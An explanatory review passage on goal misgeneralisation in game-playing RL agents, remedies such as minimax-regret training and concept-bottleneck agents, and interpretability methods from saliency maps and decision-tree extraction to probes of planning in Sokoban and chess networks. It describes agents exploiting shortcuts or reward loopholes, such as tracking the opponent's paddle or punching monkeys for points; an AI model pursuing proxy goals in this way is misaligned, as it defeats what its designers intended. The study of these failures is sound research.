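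The model predicted the preferred object from an agent's training history with 87.71% accuracy, using only 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Accuracy fell to 77.28% when the model used only the most recent goal, and to 79.03% when it left out the chance of reaching neither object. It was 87.10% when the model ignored the order of the two goals, so on average the order made little difference. The researchers measured these accuracies on the same data they used to fit the model, but its prediction error was almost as low on held-out training histories. They used one network design, one learning method and one run per training history, so the ranking of colours and shapes may not carry over to other agents.

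### Making the cues disagree

The most direct remedy is to train on situations where the shortcut fails. Langosco and colleagues made goal misgeneralisation much less common in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level.

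Varied training helps only if the variety affects the misleading cue. CoinRun's endless different layouts did not help while the coin stayed at the end of the level. Sometimes the variety also has to be large. In a maze task, agents learned to use the top-right corner as a cue when the cheese always lay near it, and they kept doing so until the cheese could appear over quite a wide area.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why an agent may keep following a shortcut even if it fails in a few training levels. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that the shortcut fails in a fraction α of training levels. A policy that always follows the shortcut then loses at most α in average return, or 0.02 if the shortcut fails in 2% of levels. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible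 average, it can end with this policy whenever α is no larger than ε. This proves that ordinary training can leave the shortcut in place, not that it will, and the CoinRun result shows that having 2% of such levels is sometimes enough to prevent this.

Their alternative is to choose training levels by regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best possible policy on level θ:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

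An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep producing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly drawn levels, but still failed in some cases. The proof assumes that the simulator can produce the informative levels and that the reward is correct in them. For Pong, someone would still have to build an opponent that sometimes stops following the ball.

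Data augmentation, which alters the training pictures without changing the game, is easier to apply but usually weaker. In Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game, for example, adding random rectangles often produced small gains. Augmentation discourages an agent from relying only on the cues it disturbs. Recolouring the Pong screen would leave the opponent's paddle level with the ball. Random rectangles would sometimes hide the paddle, but they would also hide the ball.

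Armstrong, who works at the company Aligned AI, and colleagues instead had their program propose possible goals and let a person choose. The program used unrewarded pictures from 50 changed CoinRun levels to generate two candidates, roughly "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person could pick the correct one by comparing two pictures. After further training on the changed levels, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of new ones, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. However, the algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it on only one game.

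### Agents that decide through readable concepts

The agents that exposed the Pong shortcut, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), split the policy into three steps. The first turns the picture into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. The second calculates relations between objects, such as distance and speed, using formulas people chose. The third selects an action based only on those relations. A small neural network learns this third step, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests. In a skiing game, for example, one test sends the skier right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

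Because the concepts have names, a person can delete one. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible paddle. They call agents with this kind of human help "guided", and they also gave some of them extra rewards. The table shows average scores on five of the nine games they tested.

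| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot without guidance | Guided SCoBot | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |

Removing the shortcut didn't hurt the agent's performance in Pong, so the agent never needed the shortcut. Guidance doesn't always help, as the Boxing scores show. The comparison also somewhat favors SCoBots, because all the agents trained for only 20 million frames, a tenth as many as in the HackAtari study.

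The first step was also unrealistically easy, because the researchers took the objects' positions from the console's memory instead of finding them in the picture. When they simulated a poorer detector, with 5% of objects missing and typical position errors of 3 pixels, neural-network versions of the agents still learned comparable policies on every game but Kangaroo. The object lists also cannot describe a maze, and an agent needs information about the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man.

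The unguided SCoBot had learned the paddle shortcut too. Its readable concepts made the fault visible, but a person still had to notice it and know which object to remove.

The HackAtari tests show how much it helps to give agents objects instead of pixels, without correcting each new fault. Blüml and colleagues ran several object-based agents on the same 15 modified games they gave to people. Colour changes had very little effect, which is almost guaranteed because a list of positions is the same whether the boxer is red or white. A detector working from real pictures might still miss a red boxer. The tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games, clearly better than the standard PPO agent that learns from pixels. Most gameplay changes still defeated the object-based agents, which can know exactly where everything is and still have learned the wrong relation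 between those things.

### Is a shortcut really a mistake?

An agent that follows the opponent's paddle has arguably solved the game it was given, since nothing in its training indicated that the opponent might stop. If the paddle is easier to read than the ball, following it may even be the best policy for ordinary Pong. An engineer who could guarantee that the game would never change would have little reason to remove this behavior.

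This defence works for the training game, but the agent does badly against the lazy opponent even though the scoring is the same. Langosco and colleagues use the same test to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly chosen reward. In Kangaroo, for instance, punching monkeys can earn more than rescuing the joey, so an agent that stays on the bottom floor punching monkeys is doing what the reward encourages, and the designer is at fault. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has misgeneralised its goal, because it gets less of the reward it was trained on.

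A high training score can also hide the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found that an irrelevant tag made a language model trained by reinforcement learning search the web more often on maths problems, by 39.2 percentage points, while its accuracy barely changed.

The objection is strongest when the designer's intention is unclear. An agent trained to reach a yellow line cannot know whether the designer cared about the color or the shape, and a person given only the same examples might also choose the gem. In Pong and CoinRun, the rules of the game determine which cues matter, but the agent can learn this only if its training includes cases where the cues conflict or if its designers restrict the cues it can use.

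## What can explanation methods say about an agent's decision?

Delfosse and colleagues could spot the paddle shortcut because their SCoBots choose actions from named quantities, such as the distance between the two paddles. Most deep agents turn pixels into a number for each action, with no named quantities in between. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining how these agents get from pixels to actions, several of them borrowed from work on image classifiers.

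Agents are harder to explain than classifiers. A researcher can compare a classifier's answer with a label, but nobody has labelled every frame of Pong with the correct joystick move. An agent may also make a move to set up something that isn't on the screen yet, such as a steep shot 20 frames later. And because the agent's moves affect what it sees next, an explanation of one decision may leave out the earlier choices that led to the situation.

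*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out another complication: in agents such as DQN, Q(s, a) combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. If Q is 0.72 for "up" and 0.70 for "down", nearly all of the 0.72 reflects a favourable position, and only the difference of 0.02 matters for the choice. A method that accounts for the 0.72 mostly explains why the agent expects to win the point, not why it moves up.

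### What the methods try to explain

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they aim to explain the agent's whole policy, a stretch of its behaviour, or a single action. Some papers appear under more than one heading.

| Target | Examples | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | Copying the network into a decision tree; showing a selection of important moments | 176 |
| Stretch of behaviour | Marking the moments that led to a lost game of Pong | 13 |
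| Single action | Saliency maps; counterfactual states; splitting the reward into parts | 85 |

It is often hard to tell which method to prefer. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 compare their method with another.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* introduced a widely used version that blurs one small area at a time and measures how much the output changes. For a frame I, the blurred version is

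I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

calculated pixel by pixel. A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The area's score is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u lists the network's raw scores for the actions, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for "up" and 0.5 for "down", and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2 and 0.9. Then S = ½ (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.40. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction and colours the frame by the results. A frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 blurred copies, so the network has to run 257 times to explain one moment of play. The same procedure applied to V shows which areas affect the value estimate.

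The method can reveal when an agent relies on a crude shortcut. In one test, the researchers added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed which move an expert agent would make. Agents trained to copy the expert with these hints looked as if they played the same way as agents trained with random hints, but their maps differed clearly in all three games tested. The test favoured the method, because the hints had their own place on the screen and no legitimate role in the game.

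One weakness of the formula is that it counts changes to the scores of all the actions. If blurring an area raises both raw scores by 1, then S = ½ (1² + 1²) = 1.0, more than twice the ball's score in the example, but the action probabilities stay the same. Huber and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they replaced the weights in a DQN's output layer with random numbers. The blurring method's maps changed relatively little, although they should have changed greatly because that layer has the most direct influence on the decision. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on what the layer had learned.

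They also tested whether the marked pixels affect the network's output. Starting from a completely obscured screen, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those rated most important, and measured how quickly the output for the original action recovered. They tried five mapping methods on 1,000 states from each of four games, and none did well on every version of the test. The results depended heavily on whether the screen was obscured with black or with random noise. In one version that used noise and measured the agent's preference for the chosen action, randomly drawn maps beat all the methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders, although changing the methods' settings later fixed this.

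### Why highlighting the ball does not settle the matter

Even a map that passed every such test could not show which object drives a Pong agent's move. The toy agent gives the ball's height a weight of 0.2 and the opponent's paddle a weight of 0.8. Its move also depends on where its own paddle is, so a map would highlight the ball and both paddles. A map would highlight the same three objects for a sounder agent with the weights reversed.

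An object's brightness depends partly on how badly the blur disrupts it, so the brighter object is not always the one that matters more. Suppose blurring shifts the agent's reading of the ball's height by 12 pixels and its reading of the much larger paddle's height by 2. The aim then moves by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 pixels when the ball is blurred and by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 when the paddle is. Because the formula squares these changes, the ball is more than twice as bright, although the paddle has four times the weight.

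A dark area can also mislead. The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* had a memory of earlier frames, and its map often left the approaching ball dark. The researchers attributed this to the ball's predictable movement, which meant the agent barely needed the current frame to follow it. If so, the agent could depend heavily on the ball without the map showing it.

A test can separate the ball's influence on the agent's decision from that of the opponent's paddle only by moving one while the other stays still, as happens with the lazy opponent.

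### Testing what people read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen applied the same reasoning to published claims. They found 46 claims in 90 papers that relied on saliency maps, 40 of which proposed explanations for the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

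The researchers rewrote such claims in a testable form: if certain objects are bright on the map, then the agent has learned to recognise a certain thing, and this produces a certain behaviour. They then changed the game itself instead of blurring pixels. They used agents trained with a policy-gradient method and ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can choose the position of every object.

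Their first test was on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel lights up on the map. If this brightness showed that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, it should have moved with the wall when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways. Instead, the tunnel became fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was. However, the researchers measured only the map here, so the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in some positions.

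In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as bright as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The researchers tried resetting the score to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Every change affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, and the random numbers and resets did the most harm. Yet the score's brightness hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would harm the agent.

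Enemies in Amidar also seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, a false pattern that suggested the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, this had essentially no effect on brightness.

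Tests on two games and one type of agent show that these inferences can fail, but not how often. Atrey and her colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* illustrates the first step with Ms. Pac-Man. The maps suggested that weak agents were not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it contained no penalty for being caught.

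### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a slightly altered picture in which the agent would have acted differently. In a Space Invaders example, an agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were removed. This explanation is more specific than a saliency map because it shows what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generate such pictures with several extra neural networks. They first let the trained agent play for 25 million steps and record each frame with its action probabilities. One network, the encoder, learns to compress a frame into 16 numbers. A second learns to predict the action probabilities from those numbers, while the encoder learns to prevent this by removing the cues that drive the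 decision. A third, the generator, learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Since the 16 numbers lack those cues, the generator has to infer them from the probabilities.

To find out why the agent did not choose action a′, the program takes the agent's own internal summary of the frame, recoded as a point w₀, and looks for the nearest point w at which a′ becomes the agent's top choice:

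minimise ‖w − w₀‖² subject to a′ having the highest probability at w

The generator then produces a frame using the action probabilities at w. The user sees the original frame, the altered one and a picture that highlights the differences. Each agent needs its own networks, usually trained on 25 million frames, though Olson and colleagues got meaningful pictures with a tenth of that.

Some of the pictures show impossible game states. In Seaquest, where the player controls one submarine, the generator once drew two. The search also makes a′ the top choice only at the internal point w, not in the finished picture, so the agent might still choose the original action if it were given that picture. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) presents a later method that changes the agent's decision more reliably, with smaller edits and in less time, but some of its pictures still contain unnatural details.

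A realistic picture may also change too much at once. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so a generator trained on it would probably move both, and the user would still not know which one mattered. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not cover the long-term reasons for an action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few attempts to use counterfactuals with agents, and Saulières lists only five works on counterfactual states.

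### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition deals with those longer-term reasons. Before training, the designer splits the reward into meaningful types, such as points for fruit and penalties for lost lives. The agent then learns a separate value estimate for each type c, and these add up to the usual one:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sums match only if every part is based on the same future behaviour. If the estimate for fruit were based on the agent going left next and the estimate for the joey on it going right, the total would include rewards that the agent could not collect on any single route.

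*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to compare two actions with these estimates. The reward difference explanation subtracts one list of values from the other:

Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q⃗(s, a₁) − Q⃗(s, a₂)

Here is an invented example from Kangaroo, in which the agent can climb a ladder or stay and punch monkeys.

| Reward type | Climb | Punch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
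| Reaching the joey | 3.5 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| Punching monkeys | 0.5 | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Losing a life | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |

The agent climbs because the expected reward it gains from the joey and the fruit exceeds what it gives up from monkeys and safety. With dozens of reward types, a list of these gains and losses becomes hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 2.6, so the joey's advantage of 3.0 is enough by itself.

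These numbers come from the same estimates that the agent uses to choose, so no second model is needed to interpret them. However, the designer has to plan to split the reward in advance, and the reward must have meaningful parts. In Pong, the only parts are points won and points lost. Splitting them might show that an agent moves up to avoid losing a point, but not whether it found the right height from the ball or from the opponent. The estimates can also be wrong, and the table would not show if the agent had greatly overrated its chance of reaching the joey.

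### Summaries of critical moments

Someone who wants to know what an agent is generally like could watch it play for hours, but most of the footage would be uninformative. Summary methods pick out the moments when the choice of action matters most. A common measure of a state's importance is

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

If the ball is about to pass the agent's paddle and the Q values are 0.8 for "up" and −0.9 for "down", the state's importance is 1.7. If the ball is travelling away and the values are 0.31 and 0.29, the importance is 0.02. HIGHLIGHTS, one of the methods in Saulières's survey, selects the most important states and shows each as a short clip with the moments before and after. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids clips that are too similar. The method needs only a recording of the agent's play and its Q values, so it takes far fewer resources than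 training a generator.

The selection can be unrepresentative. Huber and colleagues needed ten Pac-Man states that could stand in for 1,000 when they tuned their saliency methods. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did well only when they required the states to be very different from one another. With a weak requirement, it did worse than random selection. A person watching ten nearly identical narrow escapes would have a similar problem. The measure also relies on the agent's estimates, so the summary will omit a dangerous situation if the agent wrongly estimates that every action would turn out equally well. Finally, clips show what the agent did, but the viewer has to guess why.

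### Copying a network into a decision tree

Another approach is to build a readable copy of the entire policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. VIPER needs the trained network, its Q values and a description of each state by quantities such as positions and speeds.

The network first plays some games, and the program records each state with the action the network chose. It fits a tree to these examples and lets the tree play. The tree makes mistakes and so reaches states that the network would have avoided. The program records what the network would have done there, adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the best tree.

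When it fits a tree, VIPER draws examples in proportion to

ℓ(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q, this equals the importance measure used for summaries. The dangerous Pong state above, with an importance of 1.7, would therefore appear 85 times as often as the harmless one. A small tree cannot get every state right, and this weighting prioritizes the states where errors do the most harm.

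In Atari Pong, 80 rounds of ten games each produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the original DQN did. An earlier imitation method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The 769-node tree contains 384 yes-or-no tests, though any one decision uses only a few of them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can look up the rule behind each action in a large VIPER tree but could not realistically work through the tree unaided. VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

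### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the system it is supposed to explain. For a copied policy π̂, one natural measure is the probability that it chooses the same action as the original:

F = P(π̂(s) = π(s)), for states s drawn from a distribution D

High fidelity does not guarantee a similar score. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor that has a large prize down a turning near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the turning. A copy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the turning, but wins nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with it almost everywhere, but wins almost as much as the best policy.

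Fidelity also depends on D, the states used to compare the tree with the network. In ordinary Pong, a tree that follows the ball and a network that follows the opponent's paddle would nearly always make the same move. Against a lazy opponent, their moves would differ. The tree would still play Pong well, but it would explain the network's moves incorrectly.

This could well have happened in the VIPER experiment. The DQN learned from the full picture, including the opponent's paddle, but the tree received only quantities describing the ball and the agent's own paddle. The tree therefore could not have reproduced the shortcut, however much the DQN relied on it. Nobody tested that DQN against a lazy opponent, but the DQN in the HackAtari study did badly against one. This limitation of the tree hardly mattered to Bastani and colleagues, because they wanted it to replace the network, not explain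 it.

A copy of a network can introduce faults as well as hide the network's own. In a simplified version of Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, a 31-node decision tree matched the network's perfect score over 50 games. A program that checks every possible starting position then found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, though the researchers could not rule out others. They added one test at the top of the tree and then proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected tree never loses.

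### Should the policy be readable from the start?

The main argument against building an opaque policy and explaining it afterwards is that the explanation may be false. An agent that acts on the tree itself avoids this risk, because the tree is the policy rather than an explanation of a separate one. People can also check and repair the tree, as they did in the simplified Pong game. The main argument for an opaque policy is that a readable one may perform worse, and Bastani and colleagues' results give some idea of how much worse.

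| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Only the running robot lost any performance, about 4%. The bigger problem was size, since nobody can read a tree with 9,757 nodes as a whole. So on harder tasks the choice may be between two strong policies that are both hard to understand, rather than between a strong network and a weaker readable policy. Even then, a computer can check the tree more easily. Measuring how far the inputs could shift before the Atari Pong tree changed its action took under 3 seconds per state. A comparable check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and had not finished after an hour for a fifth state.

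Training a decision tree directly is harder than training it to copy a neural network. On the pole-balancing task, an older method that refits a tree throughout training scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts, while VIPER reached 200. The trees in SCoBots also come from networks, so many readable policies are derived from opaque ones. The important decision is whether to deploy the copy, or to keep the original and use the copy to explain it. Where the copy plays as well, as in Pong, there is little reason to keep the original.

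The case for readable policies is weaker when the agent works from camera images. All the trees in the table took positions, speeds or similar quantities as input. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent readable agents for video games depend on a separate neural network to find objects in the image. A person can follow every test in such a tree and still be unable to explain why the network missed an object such as the ball.

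## Can the computation inside an agent be read directly?

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from picture to action. Unlike the inputs of a decision tree, they have no names, but some may still correspond to things people recognise, such as the height of the ball in Pong or the route the agent is about to take. A saliency map cannot show a planned route, because the route isn't in the picture. To find out whether the activations encode a planned route, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict the route from them. They then edit the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected.

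### Probes and edits

Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe's answer is the one with the highest score. The agent's own weights stay fixed throughout. A probe this simple can do little computation of its own, but researchers still need a comparison, so they train a second probe on the raw input. If it does as well as the first, the network may have contributed nothing.

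A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, not that the agent uses it. In ordinary Pong, for example, a probe could learn to estimate the ball's height from a network that tracks only the opponent's paddle, because that paddle follows the ball. A network could also track both the ball and the paddle but use only one of them to choose its move.

Editing tests for use. A common edit adds the probe's weights for the chosen answer to the activations:

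g′ = g + wₖ

This raises the score for k while the screen stays the same. If the agent then behaves as it normally would when k is true, the edited activations affect its choice. This test could still mislead in Pong if the probe was trained only on ordinary games, because wₖ might combine information about the ball and the paddle.

### Finding plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The usual research version has four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

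Some agents handle such games with a built-in planner, which searches through future moves using a model of the rules. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, has no such planner. Its memory consists of grids that line up with the board, and the network runs through its three layers three times before choosing each action. Like the Pong agents, it learns only from reward. Yet it solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps first, as if it were using the time to plan.

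In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan in its internal computation. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers came from what the agent later did.

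A probe that always answered "never" would usually be right, because the agent leaves most squares alone. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, for example) with recall R (the share of true "up" squares it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives the average F1 over the five answers, using the network's middle layer.

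| What the probe reads | Box pushes | Agent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Raw input at one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Activations at 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Raw input at 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The raw input at one square shows little more than whether it holds a wall or a box, so it is a weak baseline. Adding the neighbouring squares improves the baseline, but the activations still do much better.

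When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over the first few steps, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the first route ran through a corridor that the box would have blocked, and a longer route soon replaced it.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved 90% to 99% of the walking levels by the long route, and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. With random edits of similar size, it did so in 28% to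 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor the agent needs later. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, but solved some when the researchers wrote the correct next step into its activations.

### Extra time and harder levels

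Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and studied how extra time affected its play. Six idle steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels it could solve only with those steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The probes suggest that circling gives the network more time to plan. The planned routes grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

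The researchers also tested edits on standard hard levels, as well as on specially built ones. They made the smallest edit that raised a probe's score to a chosen level and counted how often the agent's action changed accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Successful edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |
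| Next box to be moved | 0.74 | 6% | 15% |
| Next target to be filled | 0.54 | 5% | 13% |

In the best case, an edit counts as a success if it could bring about at least one of the possible alternatives. Many of the failed edits would have made the agent push a box somewhere it could get stuck.

A probe could predict the next box fairly well, but editing the activations it read almost never changed which box the agent moved. From the F1 scores alone, someone might have concluded that the agent chooses a box first and then plans a route. The failed edits don't prove that the agent ignores this information, because they changed one square at a time and left contradictory activations elsewhere.

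### How the network builds a route

Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid covering the board. They inspected every channel and found 59 "path channels", which store future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. People can read these values without a probe.

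When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a route in several stages:

- Some weights detect boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible routes next to them.
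- Small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, carry a mark from one square to the next. Some extend routes forward from boxes and others backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
- Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along a route that has hit a wall, which weakens it and lets another route develop.
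- When two routes compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested the third stage by making the negative values positive. In one level, the planned route then went straight through a wall. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues thought it closely resembled a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the word only for a process that compares several plans by their predicted outcomes. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, though they had low confidence in this result. The process they described later is closer to search, because the strength of a route's activations partly acts as its value.

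### A failure on larger boards

The 2024 experiments had already exposed a weakness on larger boards. The network's grids can cover a board of any size, but its output stage accepts only the training size, 10 × 10 including the outer wall. The researchers replaced that stage with a simpler one that chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The modified agent solved simple zigzag mazes up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however long it waited.

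The path channels showed why. Marks fade as the kernels carry them from square to square, and on large boards the route disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 90% of a mark's strength, 21% would remain after 15 squares (0.9¹⁵) and 4% after 30. Routes on the training boards were short enough that the fading didn't matter.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. In the simplified example, each square would then pass on 108%, and the route would no longer fade. Without retraining, the real agent could solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a more complicated maze at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40, sizes at which it had previously failed. Routes still fade on much larger boards, and stronger weights can make the plan chaotic. The paper is inconsistent about the factor used for the 40 × 40 maze. Its main text gives 1.4, but its appendix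 reports that 1.2 worked and that 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop.

### Concepts and look-ahead in chess

AlphaZero, a much stronger agent, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could still read many human chess concepts from its network.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions associated with particular plans, and kept those that another program could learn from and that contained something absent from human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions with AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards found its preferred moves in such positions more often than before. Four players are too few to show how well this would work for others,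 but the result suggests that probes can find concepts beyond those people can name in advance.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built along the same lines. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied its policy network without the search program that normally accompanies it, using 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved. A probe could predict from the network's activations which square the player would move to after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The accuracy was 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

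To test whether the network used this information, the researchers slightly altered each position and copied the resulting activations for one square into the run on the original position. When they did this for the square of that future move, the odds of the correct first move fell by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved, the largest effect would have reduced 50% to about 37%.

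The network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of Leela's intermediate layers directly to its output stage to see which move each layer ranked highest. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found was present in these puzzles too. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead.

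The researchers suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they edited a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000, the edited network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Safe moves are probably right in most training games, so the preference resembles a shortcut. It did not come from the reward, because the search that supplies Leela's training targets would have put 93% of its weight on the correct moves.

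### How much can people explain this way?

The explanation of the DRC, which has 1.29 million parameters, is far more complete than that of the Leela network, which has about 109 million. Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela looks ahead in certain positions, but they could not describe its algorithm or say whether it compares different lines of play.

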